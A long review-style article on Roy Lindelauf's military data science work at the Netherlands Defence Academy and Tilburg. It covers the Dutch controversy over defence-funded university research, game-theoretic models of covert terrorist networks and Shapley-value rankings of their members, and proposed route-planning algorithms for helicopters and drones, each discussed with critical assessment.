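# Roy Lindelauf's research on military data science and AI at the Netherlands Defence Academy

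## Lindelauf's posts and the research group he leads

Roy Lindelauf is professor of data science in military operations at the Netherlands Defence Academy, which educates the officers of the Dutch armed forces. He also holds a chair in data science, safety and security at Tilburg University and heads the Data Science Centre of Excellence (DSCE), the Dutch Ministry of Defence's research and education group for data science. His early work used game theory, the mathematics of conflict and cooperation, to study terrorist networks. He later worked on algorithms for military planning and intelligence, and in recent years he has also written about how armed forces can use artificial intelligence responsibly. All three of his posts are connected to the Ministry of Defence, the Tilburg one indirectly. These connections are somewhat relevant to a dispute over defence research at Dutch universities,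 which reached a critical point in November 2026.

### The Academy and the two chairs

The Academy is more like a federation than a single school. It took its present shape in November 2005 and, according to van den Aker (2007), consisted of the Royal Naval College, the Royal Military Academy, the Netherlands Defence College, a course for top managers, an institute of military history and the Faculty of Military Sciences. Lindelauf's chair belongs to the faculty. The military academy is in Breda and the naval college is in Den Helder, and the Netherlands Defence Academy's *Contact* page lists an address for the faculty in each town. In *Oprichting Stichting Wetenschappelijk Onderwijs en Onderzoek NLDA*, a letter to parliament, Hennis-Plasschaert (2015), then defence minister, described the faculty's job as academic bachelor's and master's teaching for future officers and the associated research.

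Dutch law does not let the state award accredited academic degrees, so in 2011 the ministry created a foundation, known by its Dutch initials as SWOON, to take formal responsibility for the faculty's teaching and research. The minister's answers to the lower house, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Oprichting Stichting Wetenschappelijk Onderwijs en Onderzoek NLDA* (2011), show how little separates the foundation from the ministry. The ministry gave it about €20,000 a year for board expenses and lent it staff and buildings free of charge. The statutes guarantee the foundation's scientific independence, but the minister must approve its budget and every new board member. Members of parliament cited the Court of Audit, which had called the result a hybrid that required constant alertness to who was playing which role, and the minister replied that the roles were in balance.

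Lindelauf flew Apache attack helicopters for the Royal Netherlands Air Force and then took two master's degrees at Delft University of Technology, one in aerospace engineering, with high honours, and one in applied mathematics. He had both by 2006, according to a biography published by HCSS, a think tank in The Hague. In 2011 he received a doctorate from Tilburg University for a thesis on covert networks, which are groups whose members must communicate to act but try to hide their membership and ties. At the Academy he has built courses in game theory, network analysis, statistics and intelligence analysis.

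It is less clear when he became a professor at the Academy. Tilburg University's profile page, *Roy Lindelauf*, dates the Academy chair from 6 May 1996, ten years before he finished his master's degrees, so this is presumably when he started working for the ministry. He held both chairs by December 2023, when Leiden University's lecture notice *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Military Purposes* (2023) listed both titles.

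The Tilburg post is an endowed chair, a professorship that an outside body sets up, and usually pays for, at a university. The Endowed Chairs Foundation's *Overview Endowed Chairs* lists SWOON, the Academy's foundation, as the sponsor of Lindelauf's chair. Other sponsors at Tilburg include the chip-machine maker ASML, the accounting firm PwC, and many hospitals and care providers.

The terms of the chair are less certain. AcademicJobs' *Rate My Professor Roy Lindelauf* gives a start date of 1 June 2023, a five-year term and a subsidy from the Ministry of Defence, but a careers site where students rate their teachers is weak evidence on its own. Tilburg's own records are consistent with it. The chair is missing from the April 2023 edition of the sponsors' list, Stichting Bijzondere Leerstoelen's *Overzicht bijzondere leerstoelen* (2023), which puts the start between that spring and Leiden's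 notice in December. Tilburg names the foundation rather than the ministry, but the ministry created, staffs and supervises the foundation, so it probably funds the chair. Neither Tilburg nor the ministry has confirmed the sum or the five-year term. If the term is right, it runs until the end of May 2028.

### The Data Science Centre of Excellence

Lindelauf set up the DSCE with the faculty and the office of the ministry's chief information officer (CIO). *Leveraging Data Science for Defence in the Digital Age* (Heineken-van Dooren and Lindelauf, 2024), a chapter in a book on defence AI in different countries, explains where the centre fits. Heineken-van Dooren and Lindelauf both work there, so the chapter is an insider's account. It draws on open sources and is favourable to the ministry's plans.

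According to Heineken-van Dooren and Lindelauf, the ministry wants to be "data-driven" by 2035 and has chosen a federal design. A central CIO, appointed in 2020, sits on the ministry's executive board and provides one common platform and uniform rules for access to data. Each armed service has its own CIO who builds on that platform, and projects start in the units that know the work. A strategy for 2023 to 2027 gives priority to unmanned systems, decision support and intelligence, logistics and predictive maintenance, business operations, and safety. Because projects start in the units, some units are much further along than others. Heineken-van Dooren and Lindelauf want the advanced ones to pass on what they have learned, with the DSCE as the main hub for research and teaching.

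They are fairly modest about results, writing that most Dutch defence AI was still in research or development. Their three examples of AI in use are a data laboratory in the ministry's IT command, an army unit that took unmanned ground vehicles to Lithuania with an infantry platoon, and a military police team that experiments with sensors and language models. "In use" is a generous description, since one of the laboratory's two showcase projects only investigates whether machine learning can detect submarines in satellite images.

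The DSCE operates alongside this work but does not direct it. It teaches officers in training, does academic research, and sends researchers to advise the services' warfare centres when the centres rewrite doctrine, the armed forces' written guidance on how to fight.

The centre is based in Tilburg, not at the Academy's own sites. The ministry announced its arrival at the opening of MindLabs, a shared building in the city's railway district, as Innovation Origins' *Opening of MindLabs by MAI* reports. The centre took part of the third floor. Its neighbours include Tilburg University, a school of journalism and the publisher of the regional newspaper, according to IO+'s *MindLabs Tilburg welcomes Defense Academy as a new partner*. The centre's subjects there include cybersecurity, algorithms for military decisions and countering misinformation. Lindelauf told IO+ that MindLabs suited the centre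 because it could work closely there with other knowledge institutions, and he named Tilburg University's department of cognitive science and AI.

Lindelauf leads both the ministry's group and the Tilburg University unit that works with it. The university's *Department of Cognitive Science and Artificial Intelligence* page lists him as leader of its Data Science, Safety and Security unit. By 2026 the unit belonged to a Department of Intelligent Systems, according to his entry in b2match's *Defence Tech Day 2026*.

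The most concrete description of their joint work is in a job advertisement, Tilburg University's *Full professor 'Cybersecurity'*, which closed in November 2025. It describes existing projects with the ministries of Defence, Justice, and Infrastructure and Water Management, mostly through the DSCE. The projects cover simulations, intrusion detection and cyber ranges, which are closed practice networks for attack and defence. According to the careers site AcademicJobs, Lindelauf also leads projects with the Joint Sigint Cyber Unit, the signals-intelligence and cyber unit shared by the two Dutch intelligence services. Intrusion detection is the kind of work such a unit would want, but AcademicJobs is the only source for the partnership.

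The group is small, and several of its members are serving officers. The roles given here come from the programme of the *DSCE Conference*, the first conference held by the Data Science Centre of Excellence. Lieutenant Colonel Herwin Meerveld coordinates the centre. His doctoral research at Tilburg concerns data science for strategic military decisions, according to his Tilburg University page, and he has a master's degree in war studies. Major Mitchel Oosterwaal, who also coordinates the centre's data work, and Thomas Quadt are doctoral students too, both working on AI as decision support, meaning software that informs or proposes a decision that a human then takes. Marianne Kramer's doctorate covers computer vision and explainable AI, the attempt to show people why a model reached its output. Timo Westlake is a fifth doctoral student, whose subject is not listed in the programme. Mark Patrick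 Roeling and Andries van Beek are assistant professors of data science, and both led the conference's session on cyber and AI. Marierose Heineken-van Dooren coordinates education and chaired the conference.

Researchers often hold appointments at both institutions. *Data Science in Military Decision-Making*, by Meerveld and Lindelauf, lists the DSCE and Tilburg University as affiliations for both men.

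The conference took place at MindLabs on 2 March, almost certainly in 2026. The programme gives no year, but 2 March was a Monday in 2026 and a Sunday in 2025. The organisers planned for 150 people and twenty posters. The guests included Colonel Arnel David, director of the US Army's Task Force Maven, the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan, and the computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian of Northwestern University. One morning keynote dealt with lessons from bringing AI into military operations, and participants then split into working sessions. In one, they practised making decisions under time pressure, with and without data, to find out when a dashboard helps and when it hinders. Lindelauf, Kramer and Heineken-van Dooren ran another on the minimum requirements for responsible AI, including compliance with the law of war. Nine of the sixteen listed speakers came from the centre or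 the Academy and two more from the ministry, so the Dutch defence organisation was largely presenting its own work.

### The dispute over defence research at universities

On 19 November 2026 the national student union LSVb and the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel (Stop the Arms Trade) published a "Zwartboek" (a black book of grievances) about the military's place in higher education. Könning and Akkerman (2026) collected cases from twelve universities, a university hospital and a range of colleges in *Onderwijs en onderzoek voor oorlogsvoorbereiding. Waar is het vraagteken?* Hemmer reports in *LSVb raises concerns over ‘growing influence of Defence sector’* that their central charge is that the defence ministry is gaining a structural foothold through research, teaching and recruitment.

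Tilburg is among the cases, with a chapter headed STEADFAST, the name of a project on mini-drones for military decision-making. Neither the foreword nor the table of contents mentions Lindelauf, his chair or the DSCE. The foreword does discuss his faculty at the Academy, which became a network member of UNL, the association of Dutch universities, in March 2026 to gain access to its members' expertise.

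Seventeen academics signed that foreword, including Michiel Bot of Tilburg. They object largely to how universities decide on military partnerships. They argue that the association and university boards can agree to these partnerships without going through the elected councils that normally oversee such decisions, and that the ethics committees for outside partners are nearly invisible. They also write that some colleagues no longer dare to criticise the partnerships openly, at a time when universities face cuts and defence has money. Bot made a similar point in NPO Radio 1's *Defensie krijgt steeds meer grip op onderwijs*, saying that close cooperation sometimes gets in the way of critical discussion. The signatories base their claim about fear on their own experience and that of people they know, not on a survey. Their claim about procedure is easier to check, and would be more serious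 if true.

Defence minister Ruben Brekelmans told students and staff in Eindhoven that the country could not stay safe and strong unless science, business and defence worked together (Brekelmans (2025), in *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij opening academisch jaar 2025-2026 TU Eindhoven*). In October 2024 AWTI, the government's advisory council on science and technology, had already urged mobilising the country's entire knowledge system for defence research, with more direction from the ministry. A government paper for the Tweede Kamer linked the effort to a wish to depend less on suppliers outside Europe. By July 2026 a secure research centre had opened on the Delft campus. NL Times' *New military tech hub opens at TU Delft to explore military drones* (2026) linked the centre to a new defence white paper in which drones are expected to become a cornerstone of operations. State secretary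 Derk Boswijk opened the centre with a call to break down the walls between defence and scientists, and the foreword's signatories have since criticised him for that phrase.

The universities have their own reasons for working with defence. In September 2026, after a series of talks about academic freedom, their association signed a letter of intent with Boswijk. In *Universiteiten willen nog meer samenwerken met Defensie*, Belleman (2026) quotes the association's chair, Caspar van den Berg, who argued that universities can do independent research only in a free and peaceful world, so helping defence also protects them. Van den Berg also pointed out that the research covers trauma among veterans and decision-making in a crisis as well as weapons technology. Belleman calls academic freedom the sore point, because open research with international colleagues can clash with the secrecy that defence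 may demand.

These arguments partly address different questions. One can accept everything Brekelmans and Van den Berg claim about the threat and still ask who approved a given partnership and what its researchers may publish. A letter signed by the association's chair is exactly the kind of decision criticised in the foreword. Linthorst (2026) reported in *Studenten in actie tegen ‘militarisering’ hoger onderwijs* that the student union called for protests across the country on 20 November. On the same day, Beckerman (2026), a Socialist member of parliament, asked the education minister in *Het artikel 'De band tussen universiteiten en defensie wordt steeds hechter'* whether institutions should be able to hold a fundamental conversation about such cooperation.

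Lindelauf's position shows why the question is fair, although the critics' foreword does not discuss his case. Tilburg University discloses who sponsors his chair, and he and Meerveld publish at least some of their work openly. Any work with an intelligence unit would be much harder for outsiders to judge. The university is also deliberately expanding its ties with Defence. It wanted its new cybersecurity professor to work most closely with Lindelauf's unit, and it made expanding its partnerships with Defence and the other two ministries part of the job.

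## Game-theoretic models of terrorist networks, 2008 to 2018

The partnership between the Academy and Tilburg University is older than Lindelauf's chair. In 2009 he was working in the Academy's military operations section and doing his doctoral research at Tilburg's department of econometrics and operations research. In a Dutch article for military readers, Lindelauf (2009) described the mathematical methods he was developing for counterterrorism and counter-insurgency. They came mostly from game theory and from graph theory, which represents a group as points (the members) joined by lines (their contacts). The Tilburg game theorists Peter Borm and Herbert Hamers supervised the resulting thesis, *Design and analysis of covert networks, affiliations and projects* (2011), and co-wrote many of the related papers. The papers deal with what shape a covert network should have if its members want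 to act and stay hidden, and with which members matter most.

### Secrecy against information

A covert network needs contacts, but they can also expose it. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009) expressed this dilemma as a calculation with two scores in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*.

The information score measures how easily messages travel. It is the number of ordered pairs of members, counting A to B and B to A separately, divided by the sum of the lengths of the shortest chains of contacts between each pair. The score equals 1 when everyone knows everyone, and it falls as messages need more steps.

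The secrecy score is the expected share of the network that stays hidden after the authorities find one member at random and then find each of that member's contacts with probability p. In a network of n members and m links, the average member has 2m/n contacts, so the authorities expose 1 + 2pm/n people on average. Subtracting that from n and dividing by n gives a secrecy score of (n² − n − 2pm)/n².

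The best network is the one with the highest product of its secrecy and information scores. An earlier version of the paper, *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks* (2008), justifies this with John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which picks the outcome that maximises the product of two parties' gains over having no deal. This is an analogy, with secrecy and information in place of the two parties. Using a product is sensible here because a network with no secrecy scores zero however well its members communicate. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers assume that the two goals have equal weight, and they include an example of how the best structure changes without that assumption.

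A network of five members shows how the model works. In a star, one member knows the other four, who do not know each other. The distances between the 20 ordered pairs add up to 32 steps, so information is 20/32, or 0.625. Secrecy is 0.8 − 0.32p, and the product of the two is 0.5 − 0.2p. In a complete network, where everyone knows everyone, information is 1, so secrecy and the product are both 0.8(1 − p). The two networks both score 0.4 at p = 0.5. The complete network scores higher when p is lower (0.64 to 0.46 at p = 0.2), and the star scores higher when p is higher (0.34 to 0.16 at p = 0.8).

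Lindelauf and colleagues proved that, with equal chances of discovery, the optimal connected network is always either the star or the complete network, depending on p. The switch comes at one half for groups of any size. As long as nobody is more than two steps from anybody else, the product depends only on the number of links. When p is below one half, the information gained from each extra link outweighs the secrecy lost, so the optimal network has every possible link. When p is above one half, the loss outweighs the gain, so the optimal network is the star, which has the fewest links that keep a network connected and still keeps everyone within two steps. A network with longer chains has the same secrecy for the same number of links but less information, so it is never optimal.

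The result therefore depends heavily on p, which outsiders rarely know. *R/secrecy.R*, a software implementation of the paper's formulas, includes a warning that a reasonable value of p may not be obvious.

The assumption that everyone is equally likely to be discovered is also strong. It may be reasonable when an operation is just starting, but later the people with many contacts are easier to find. In the paper's model of this later stage, an investigator moves at random from each person to one of that person's contacts, or stays put. In the long run, the chance of finding someone is proportional to their number of contacts plus one. In the five-member star, the central member's chance is 5/13, against 2/13 for each of the others. If every contact of the discovered person is exposed too, the star scores 0.23 and the complete network scores zero. A ring, in which each member knows two others,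 scores higher than both, at 0.27.

For networks in general, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers found that the best structure under this assumption is a reinforced ring (a ring with extra links) or a wheel (a ring with a hub). When they measured information by its worst case instead of its average, the best networks resembled a windmill, with small cells that share a central member.

The model therefore supports both sides of an older argument. Some scholars expect secretive groups to be sparse and decentralised, while others expect a dense group or a strong centre. Everton and Cunningham (2015), in *Dark Network Resilience in a Hostile Environment*, cite the 2009 paper for the case for a central hub, which is only half of its result. They also report evidence for several positions, partly because researchers measure centralisation differently and mix different kinds of relationship. They criticise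 Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers for not specifying which relationships their links represent, a fair complaint because a phone call and a family tie carry different risks. Oliver (2014), in *Covert networks*, a review of the field, adds that "efficiency" in this model largely means ease of communication, though a group also needs money, materials and people it can trust.

### The Bali bombers and the New York heroin network

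Lindelauf and his supervisors first tested the model on the Bali bombing of October 2002, in which Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian Islamist organisation, killed 202 people. In *On Heterogeneous Covert Networks*, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009) found that the model explained most aspects of the bombers' network. Its assumption that every contact is equally dangerous did not fit, because some of the bombers' interactions put the group at much greater risk than others.

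Lindelauf and his colleagues extended the model to allow one especially risky contact. In a given network, the best place for it is between the two members least connected to everyone else, since their discovery exposes the fewest people. The risky contact also changes which network shape is best. Among a chain, a star and a ring, the chain is best for small groups and the star for larger ones. The greater the risk, the larger the group must be before the star is best.

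This was a sensible correction, though the risk of a contact depends on trust as well as position. Everton and Cunningham give the example of Ramzi Yousef, who helped bomb the World Trade Center in 1993. He evaded the authorities as long as he recruited people he had strong ties to, but was arrested after he asked a student he hardly knew to deliver a suspicious package and the student called the American embassy.

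Bali is a rather weak test of the theory because it is a single network, reconstructed after a successful attack, and the theory has several versions, which favour quite different shapes. In *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption*, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2011) added a very different case, a heroin distribution network in New York. They examined whether either network was a "small world", in which people cluster in tight circles but short chains still connect everyone. Many open social networks are small worlds, but the Bali and heroin networks were not. Networks that balanced secrecy and information well generally were not small worlds either.

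Counterterrorism agencies often try to capture the most highly connected people. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers concluded that this works well against a network that depends on a few hubs, but less well against a balanced network, where contacts are spread more evenly and the remaining members can still reach each other. They offered this as an explanation of why global terrorist networks had survived.

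The simulation behind this argument considered only dense networks. To approximate an ideal network of 100 people, it generated 500,000 random networks and kept the one with the highest product. Each possible link had a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, so even in the sparsest setting the average member had about 30 contacts. That seems implausible for a terrorist organisation, and such a dense network would be expected to survive the loss of its best-connected members. Random networks also lack the tight clusters of a small world almost by definition, so the search was very unlikely to find one. It probably missed better networks too, because under the paper's formula a typical random network scores about 0.43 with a link probability of 0.2 and about 0.40 with 0.3. The two real networks are therefore better evidence than the simulation, but they are a small sample. Oliver's review found that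 claims about the resilience of covert networks remained largely untested.

Oliver also doubts that anyone designs these networks. She found no evidence that members can see the whole structure, let alone plan it. The model does not strictly need a designer, because the police might break up badly structured groups sooner, so that the better structured ones survive. Showing this would require data on groups that failed early, but most studies concentrate on groups known for a particular event, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

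Another weakness is that the model describes a network at a single moment. Everton and Cunningham expected groups to centralise before an attack, when they need to mobilise people and money, and to decentralise afterwards. They tested this on the network of Noordin Top, who began to break away from Jemaah Islamiyah in 2003 and organised hotel bombings in Indonesia. They found that the network changed in far more complex ways than most of the literature suggests. An agency that plans its arrests around last year's structure may be relying on outdated information.

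### Ranking the members

Lindelauf's next project was to identify the key members of terrorist networks, who are not always the people with the most contacts. Even if removing well-connected people does little damage, an agency with few surveillance teams still has to choose whom to watch. Hamers, Husslage and Lindelauf (2011) gave the shortage of surveillance teams as a reason for the work in *Centraliteitsanalyses van terroristische netwerken*, a report for the Dutch justice ministry's research centre. They developed the method in a working paper, *Game Theoretic Centrality Analysis of Terrorist Networks*, and published it as *Cooperative game theoretic centrality analysis of terrorist networks* (2013).

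Standard network analysis has several measures of centrality, or how important a member is to a network. Degree counts a person's contacts, closeness measures how few steps they are from everyone else, and betweenness measures how often they lie on the shortest route between two others. These measures use only the pattern of links. Lindelauf, Hamers and Husslage also wanted to include what an intelligence service knows about each person, such as their finances or bomb-making skills.

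Lindelauf and his colleagues treat a terrorist network as a cooperative game, a model that assigns a value to every possible group of players. They then calculate each person's Shapley value, which is the average amount the person adds to the group's value across all the orders in which members could join.

A simple example is a line of three people, A–B–C, where B knows both of the others. A group is worth 1 if it has at least two members and is connected, and 0 otherwise. A person's Shapley value is the share of the six possible joining orders in which their arrival raises the group's worth from 0 to 1. B's arrival does this in the four orders where A or C joins first, because A and C are connected only through B. In the other two orders, B joins first and the credit goes to whoever joins second. B therefore scores 2/3, while A and C score 1/6 each. This makes B four times as important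 as A by Shapley value, but only twice as important by degree.

If an agency learns that C has money and took part in an earlier attack, an analyst might give C a weight of 4 and the others a weight of 1. A connected group of two or more is worth the sum of its members' weights. B now scores about 3.2, C about 2.2 and A about 0.7. B still ranks first because A and C can work together only through B. C scores far higher than A, even though their positions in the network are identical.

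For the Bali and 11 September networks, the researchers used data on who had attended certain meetings or training camps and how radical each member was, judged partly by suicide testaments and the glorification of martyrdom. They said this made the rankings more accurate, according to Univers' *Math helps to find terrorists*. In *Computational Analysis of Connectivity Games* (2013), Michalak, Rahwan and colleagues, an outside group of computer scientists, also described the results as substantially better than those of standard measures.

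It is hard to establish whether one ranking is more accurate than another, because nobody has an independent list of how important each terrorist was. In *Leaderless Covert Networks*, Husslage, Lindelauf and Hamers (2012) found that members have similar Shapley scores in networks close to the ideal balance of secrecy and information. The differences grow when some members communicate much more than others. They concluded that the Bali network was secret, efficient and leaderless. If so, its structure gives an agency little reason to watch one suspect more than another, and a useful ranking has to come largely from the personal data.

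The personal data also determined much of the ranking in the 11 September case. *Ranking Terrorists in Networks* (Husslage, Borm and colleagues, 2014) ranked the 19 hijackers with a revised version of the measure. Five hijackers had weights above 1: Mohamed Atta and Ziad Jarrah had 4, Marwan Al-Shehhi and Khalid Al-Mihdhar had 3, and Nawaf Alhazmi had 2. All five ranked in the top six, along with Hani Hanjour, who came fifth with a weight of 1. The top five included all four pilots, but the weights came from the 9/11 Commission's report, which an analyst would not have had before the attack.

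Husslage and colleagues tested how much the ranking depended on their data. They made 1,000 versions of the 33-link network, each with up to four links randomly added or removed. The top five stayed the same in half of these versions and lost one member in another quarter. Randomly changing the weights of four hijackers usually replaced only one person in the top five. The ranking was more sensitive to the strength of a single link. In one case, strengthening the tie between the two lowest-ranked hijackers lifted both into the top five and produced a ranking further from the original than a random ranking would be on average.

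Husslage and colleagues call the ranking robust to small changes, which is mostly right for random errors, but the gaps in intelligence data are rarely random. The most careful members are the most likely to be missing altogether, and the tests changed only the links and weights of people already in the network. Oliver points out that studies also often include a terrorist's relatives, whether or not they belong to the group. And members who know how an agency ranks them can change their behaviour to look less important.

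### Networks too large for an exact answer

The number of possible joining orders grows from six for three people to about 1.7 × 10⁹⁸ for 69 people. Calculating by groups instead of orders helps, but each extra person still doubles the number of possible groups, and the exact calculation usually takes too long beyond about 25 people. Michalak and colleagues found an exact method that only goes through the connected groups, but a large network can have too many of those to go through.

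The analyst Valdis Krebs had used public sources to map 69 people in the September 11 network, including the 19 hijackers and their accomplices. In *A new approximation method for the Shapley value* (2016), Van Campen, Hamers, Lindelauf and a fourth author found a way to rank all 69. A journal published the final version in 2018.

The usual shortcut is to draw some joining orders at random and average each person's contribution over them. But a small sample may hardly ever put a particular person first or last, and a contribution can depend heavily on position. Van Campen and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the random orders into as many equal batches as there are members. To score Atta, they swap him into first place in every order in the first batch, into second place in the second batch, and so on, so that he occupies each position equally often. They then return to the original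 orders and do the same for the next person. One drawback is that the scores no longer add up exactly to the value of the whole group. In the paper's three-player example, they add up to 11.67 when the group is worth 10.

The researchers measured the error on randomly generated games whose exact Shapley values they could calculate another way. The new method reduced the average error by almost 30%. With 100 players and 5,000 orders, it cut the average percentage error from 16% to 11% in one set of tests and from 13% to 9% in another. The 11 September network has no exact values for comparison, but its top ten contained the same people whether the researchers used 10,000 orders, which took five minutes, or 500,000, which took four hours.

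The top ten is probably more reliable than the order within it, because all ten scored between 0.095 and 0.114, while the person in eleventh place scored 0.009. The ten included Atta, three other hijackers and several men who were not on the planes, such as Essid Sami Ben Khemais, a former head of operations for Al Qaeda in Italy. The table compares this ranking with the earlier one for the six hijackers who ranked highest in 2014.

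| Hijacker | Weight in 2014 | Rank among 19, Husslage and colleagues | Rank among 69, van Campen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamed Atta | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ziad Jarrah | 4 | 2 | below 15 |
| Marwan Al-Shehhi | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Nawaf Alhazmi | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Hani Hanjour | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Khalid Al-Mihdhar | 3 | 6 | 5 |

Two of the four pilots dropped out of the top ten, partly because the network was larger. Van Campen and colleagues also left out the personal weights and seem to have gone back to the 2013 rule, which gives a value of 0 to any group that is not fully connected. Suppose D, who knows only C, joins the connected pair A and B before C does. The group's value falls from 1 to 0, so D's contribution is minus 1. Husslage and colleagues had fixed this in 2014 by giving a divided group the value of its most effective connected part. Without that fix, more than half of the 69 people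 received negative scores. The top ten are probably the people whose absence would cut off part of the network. Identifying them is useful, but they are not necessarily its leaders.

In *Analysing ISIS Zerkani Network using the Shapley Value*, Hamers, Lindelauf and Husslage later applied the approach to the network behind the Paris attack of November 2015 and the Brussels attack of March 2016, this time including the personal information. In *Fast approximation of Shapley values through fractional factorial designs* (2025), Zhou, Mee and colleagues, including Hamers, improved the approximation, obtaining much more accurate results than several popular methods for the same amount of computation.

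Lindelauf also worked on search games, in which one player hides, the other looks, and each has to allow for what the other is likely to do. If there are ten equally good hiding places and the searcher has time to check only one, the hider should choose at random, because the searcher could exploit any pattern. In 2013 Lindelauf co-edited the book *Search Theory* with Steve Alpern, Robbert Fokkink, Leszek Gąsieniec and V.S. Subrahmanian, who later spoke at the DSCE's conference.

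## Algorithms for planning and intelligence, 2021 to 2026

In the 2020s, Lindelauf and his colleagues increasingly looked beyond terrorist networks to the everyday work of military staffs, such as planning flights, reading reports and preparing exercises. They mostly produced reviews, proposals and academic models, and no Dutch unit is known to use any of them routinely. Three of the main texts are chapters that Lindelauf co-wrote for his faculty's yearbook, *Towards a Data-Driven Military*, edited by Pijpers, Voskuijl and Beeres (2023).

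### Rules that forecast attacks

In a Dutch Ministry of Defence magazine in 2022, Lindelauf gave an example of what he thought such algorithms could do. In an imaginary country X, NATO has a mission and several terrorist groups are active. An algorithm uses ten years of data on 770 social, political, economic and other variables to derive rules about when a group will attack an important port. Under one rule, an attack is very likely if the group has had between zero and four leaders killed and receives money from abroad. Under another, an attack within three months is unlikely if the group is internally divided. An expert on the region then turns the rules into policy. The first leads to patrols guided by the forecasts, and the second to a deepfake video of the group's leaders meant to divide it.

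Other algorithms flag two suspicious ships heading for the port and rate how suspicious 70,000 people and businesses there are. Special forces work from a list of a hundred suspects, make some arrests and find explosives. Lindelauf said that all these models already existed in academia, but that it might be some time before the intelligence services could work with them.

The 770 variables almost certainly come from a study of Lashkar-e-Taiba, the Pakistani group that attacked Mumbai in 2008. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Develop New Methods to Combat Terrorist Group* (2012), the study had monthly data on 770 variables covering more than 20 years. Its lead author was V.S. Subrahmanian, Lindelauf's co-editor on *Search Theory*. The full study is *Computational Analysis of Terrorist Groups*, a book by Subrahmanian, Mannes and colleagues (2012). The port network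 resembles another academic model, SPINN, which used data from LinkedIn and Bloomberg to score a network of more than 74,000 people and organisations for possible links to the illicit nuclear trade.

The Maryland researchers called their results temporal probabilistic rules, which give the probability that an event will follow within a certain time when some condition holds. Rediff (2012) reported one such rule: if between 5 and 24 Lashkar operatives were arrested and put on trial, there was an 88% chance that the group would attack local forces. This figure is a frequency in past records. For example, if the condition held in 50 months and attacks followed in 44 of them, the probability is 88%. The rule is informative only if the group attacked less often at other times. If attacks followed 85% of all months, knowing about the arrests would add very little.

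A rule can fit past data well by coincidence. With 770 variables there are 296,065 possible pairs, but ten years contain only 120 months. If one pair in a thousand matched the attacks by luck, almost 300 worthless rules would look convincing. To guard against this, researchers usually test each rule on later months that the algorithm did not use. Even a rule that passes can fail when the group finds a new sponsor or changes its tactics.

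Using a rule to choose a policy is riskier still, because the rule shows only a correlation, and a policy has to act on a cause. Yet this was the purpose from the beginning, since the book's foreword describes Mannes and Subrahmanian as looking for rules to determine which actions would thwart the group. If arrests and attacks rise together, arrests might provoke attacks, or the police might arrest more people when a group is already active. In Lindelauf's example, divided groups may attack less because defeats and money problems both divide and weaken them. A deepfake would then divide a group without weakening it, and rival factions might even attack more to prove themselves.

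A different problem with the list of suspects is that real smugglers are rare. If 20 of the 70,000 people and businesses were involved, a model that caught 18 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 700 innocent ones. Keeping only the hundred highest scores would help, but most of those hundred could still be innocent.

### Helicopter routes

Planning a flight is a better-defined problem, because planners know the terrain and the limits of their aircraft. In their chapter on helicopter missions, Lindelauf, Monsuur and Voskuijl describe how people still do much of this work by hand. Experienced aviators pick the attack positions, load masters calculate weight and balance with simple tools, and planners choose routes by looking at maps. The process is slow, prone to error and poorly suited to changes during a mission.

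Lindelauf, a former Apache pilot, and his co-authors propose a chain of calculations that would offer the user several complete plans. The calculations start with the number and type of helicopters and their weapons, continue with loads, fuel and attack positions or landing zones, and end with the route. Their example is a mission in which crews search a designated area for previously unidentified targets and then direct other aircraft to attack them.

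The route calculation starts with a network of possible waypoints. Intelligence about radars and missile sites, combined with simulation, gives each leg between two waypoints a probability of detection, p. The objective is the route from A to B with the best chance of escaping detection, which is the product of (1 − p) over all its legs. Because sums are easier to minimise than products, the formula uses logarithms:

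minimise Σ −ln(1 − pᵢⱼ) xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is 1 if the route uses the leg from i to j, and 0 otherwise. The route must leave A once, arrive at B once, and leave every other waypoint as often as it enters it. This is the same problem as finding the shortest route on a road map, with risk in place of distance, and computers solve it quickly.

Suppose there are three routes from A to B. A direct flight has a 30% chance of detection, a two-leg route has chances of 10% and 15%, and a three-leg route has a 5% chance on each leg. The chances of escaping detection are 70%, 76.5% and 85.7%, so the three-leg route is best. The same formula can show which enemy installation is most worth destroying. If destroying a radar that the original plan avoided cut the risk of the direct flight to 5%, that route would become the best, at 95%, and the radar would be the most valuable target.

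Lindelauf, Monsuur and Voskuijl write that a route has to balance survival against time, but the formula includes only detection, so the three-leg route would still rank first even if it took twice as long. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the legs are independent. That assumption is wrong if one radar covers two of them, or if a crew that spots the helicopter warns the next site.

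The second step works out the exact flight path between waypoints, which are typically 15 seconds to five minutes apart. It searches for the control inputs that minimise a total that can combine exposure, fuel use and flight time, within the helicopter's limits on speed, engine power and manoeuvring. This requires a model of the helicopter, which can be anything from a single moving point to a detailed simulation with flexible rotor blades. For the Royal Netherlands Air Force, Lindelauf and his co-authors recommend new models at the simple end of this range. Detailed simulators exist for training pilots, but manufacturers usually deliver them as black boxes that are hard to build into planning software.

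For the search area itself, they suggest search games and methods for choosing which targets to visit when there are too few helicopters to cover them all. They also mention a study of drone formations in which the best formation used some aircraft as decoys to draw enemy attacks. Commanders would be less willing to use that formation with crewed aircraft.

The chapter is a survey and a blueprint. Lindelauf, Monsuur and Voskuijl do not run a mission through the whole chain, so they give no figure for the planning time it would save or the losses it would prevent. They conjecture that simulator tests could already prove the chain's value.

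### Risk against distance in drone routes

The conflict between safety and speed was the subject of a later review by Thomas Quadt, one of the DSCE's doctoral students, with Boris Čule and the three researchers who wrote the helicopter chapter. In *Dealing with Multiple Optimization Objectives for UAV Path Planning in Hostile Environments*, Quadt, Lindelauf and colleagues (2024) searched the literature from 2003 to 2024 and narrowed 848 results to 76 papers. They left out papers that, like the route formula in the helicopter chapter, minimised only threat or only distance, because these ignore the conflict.

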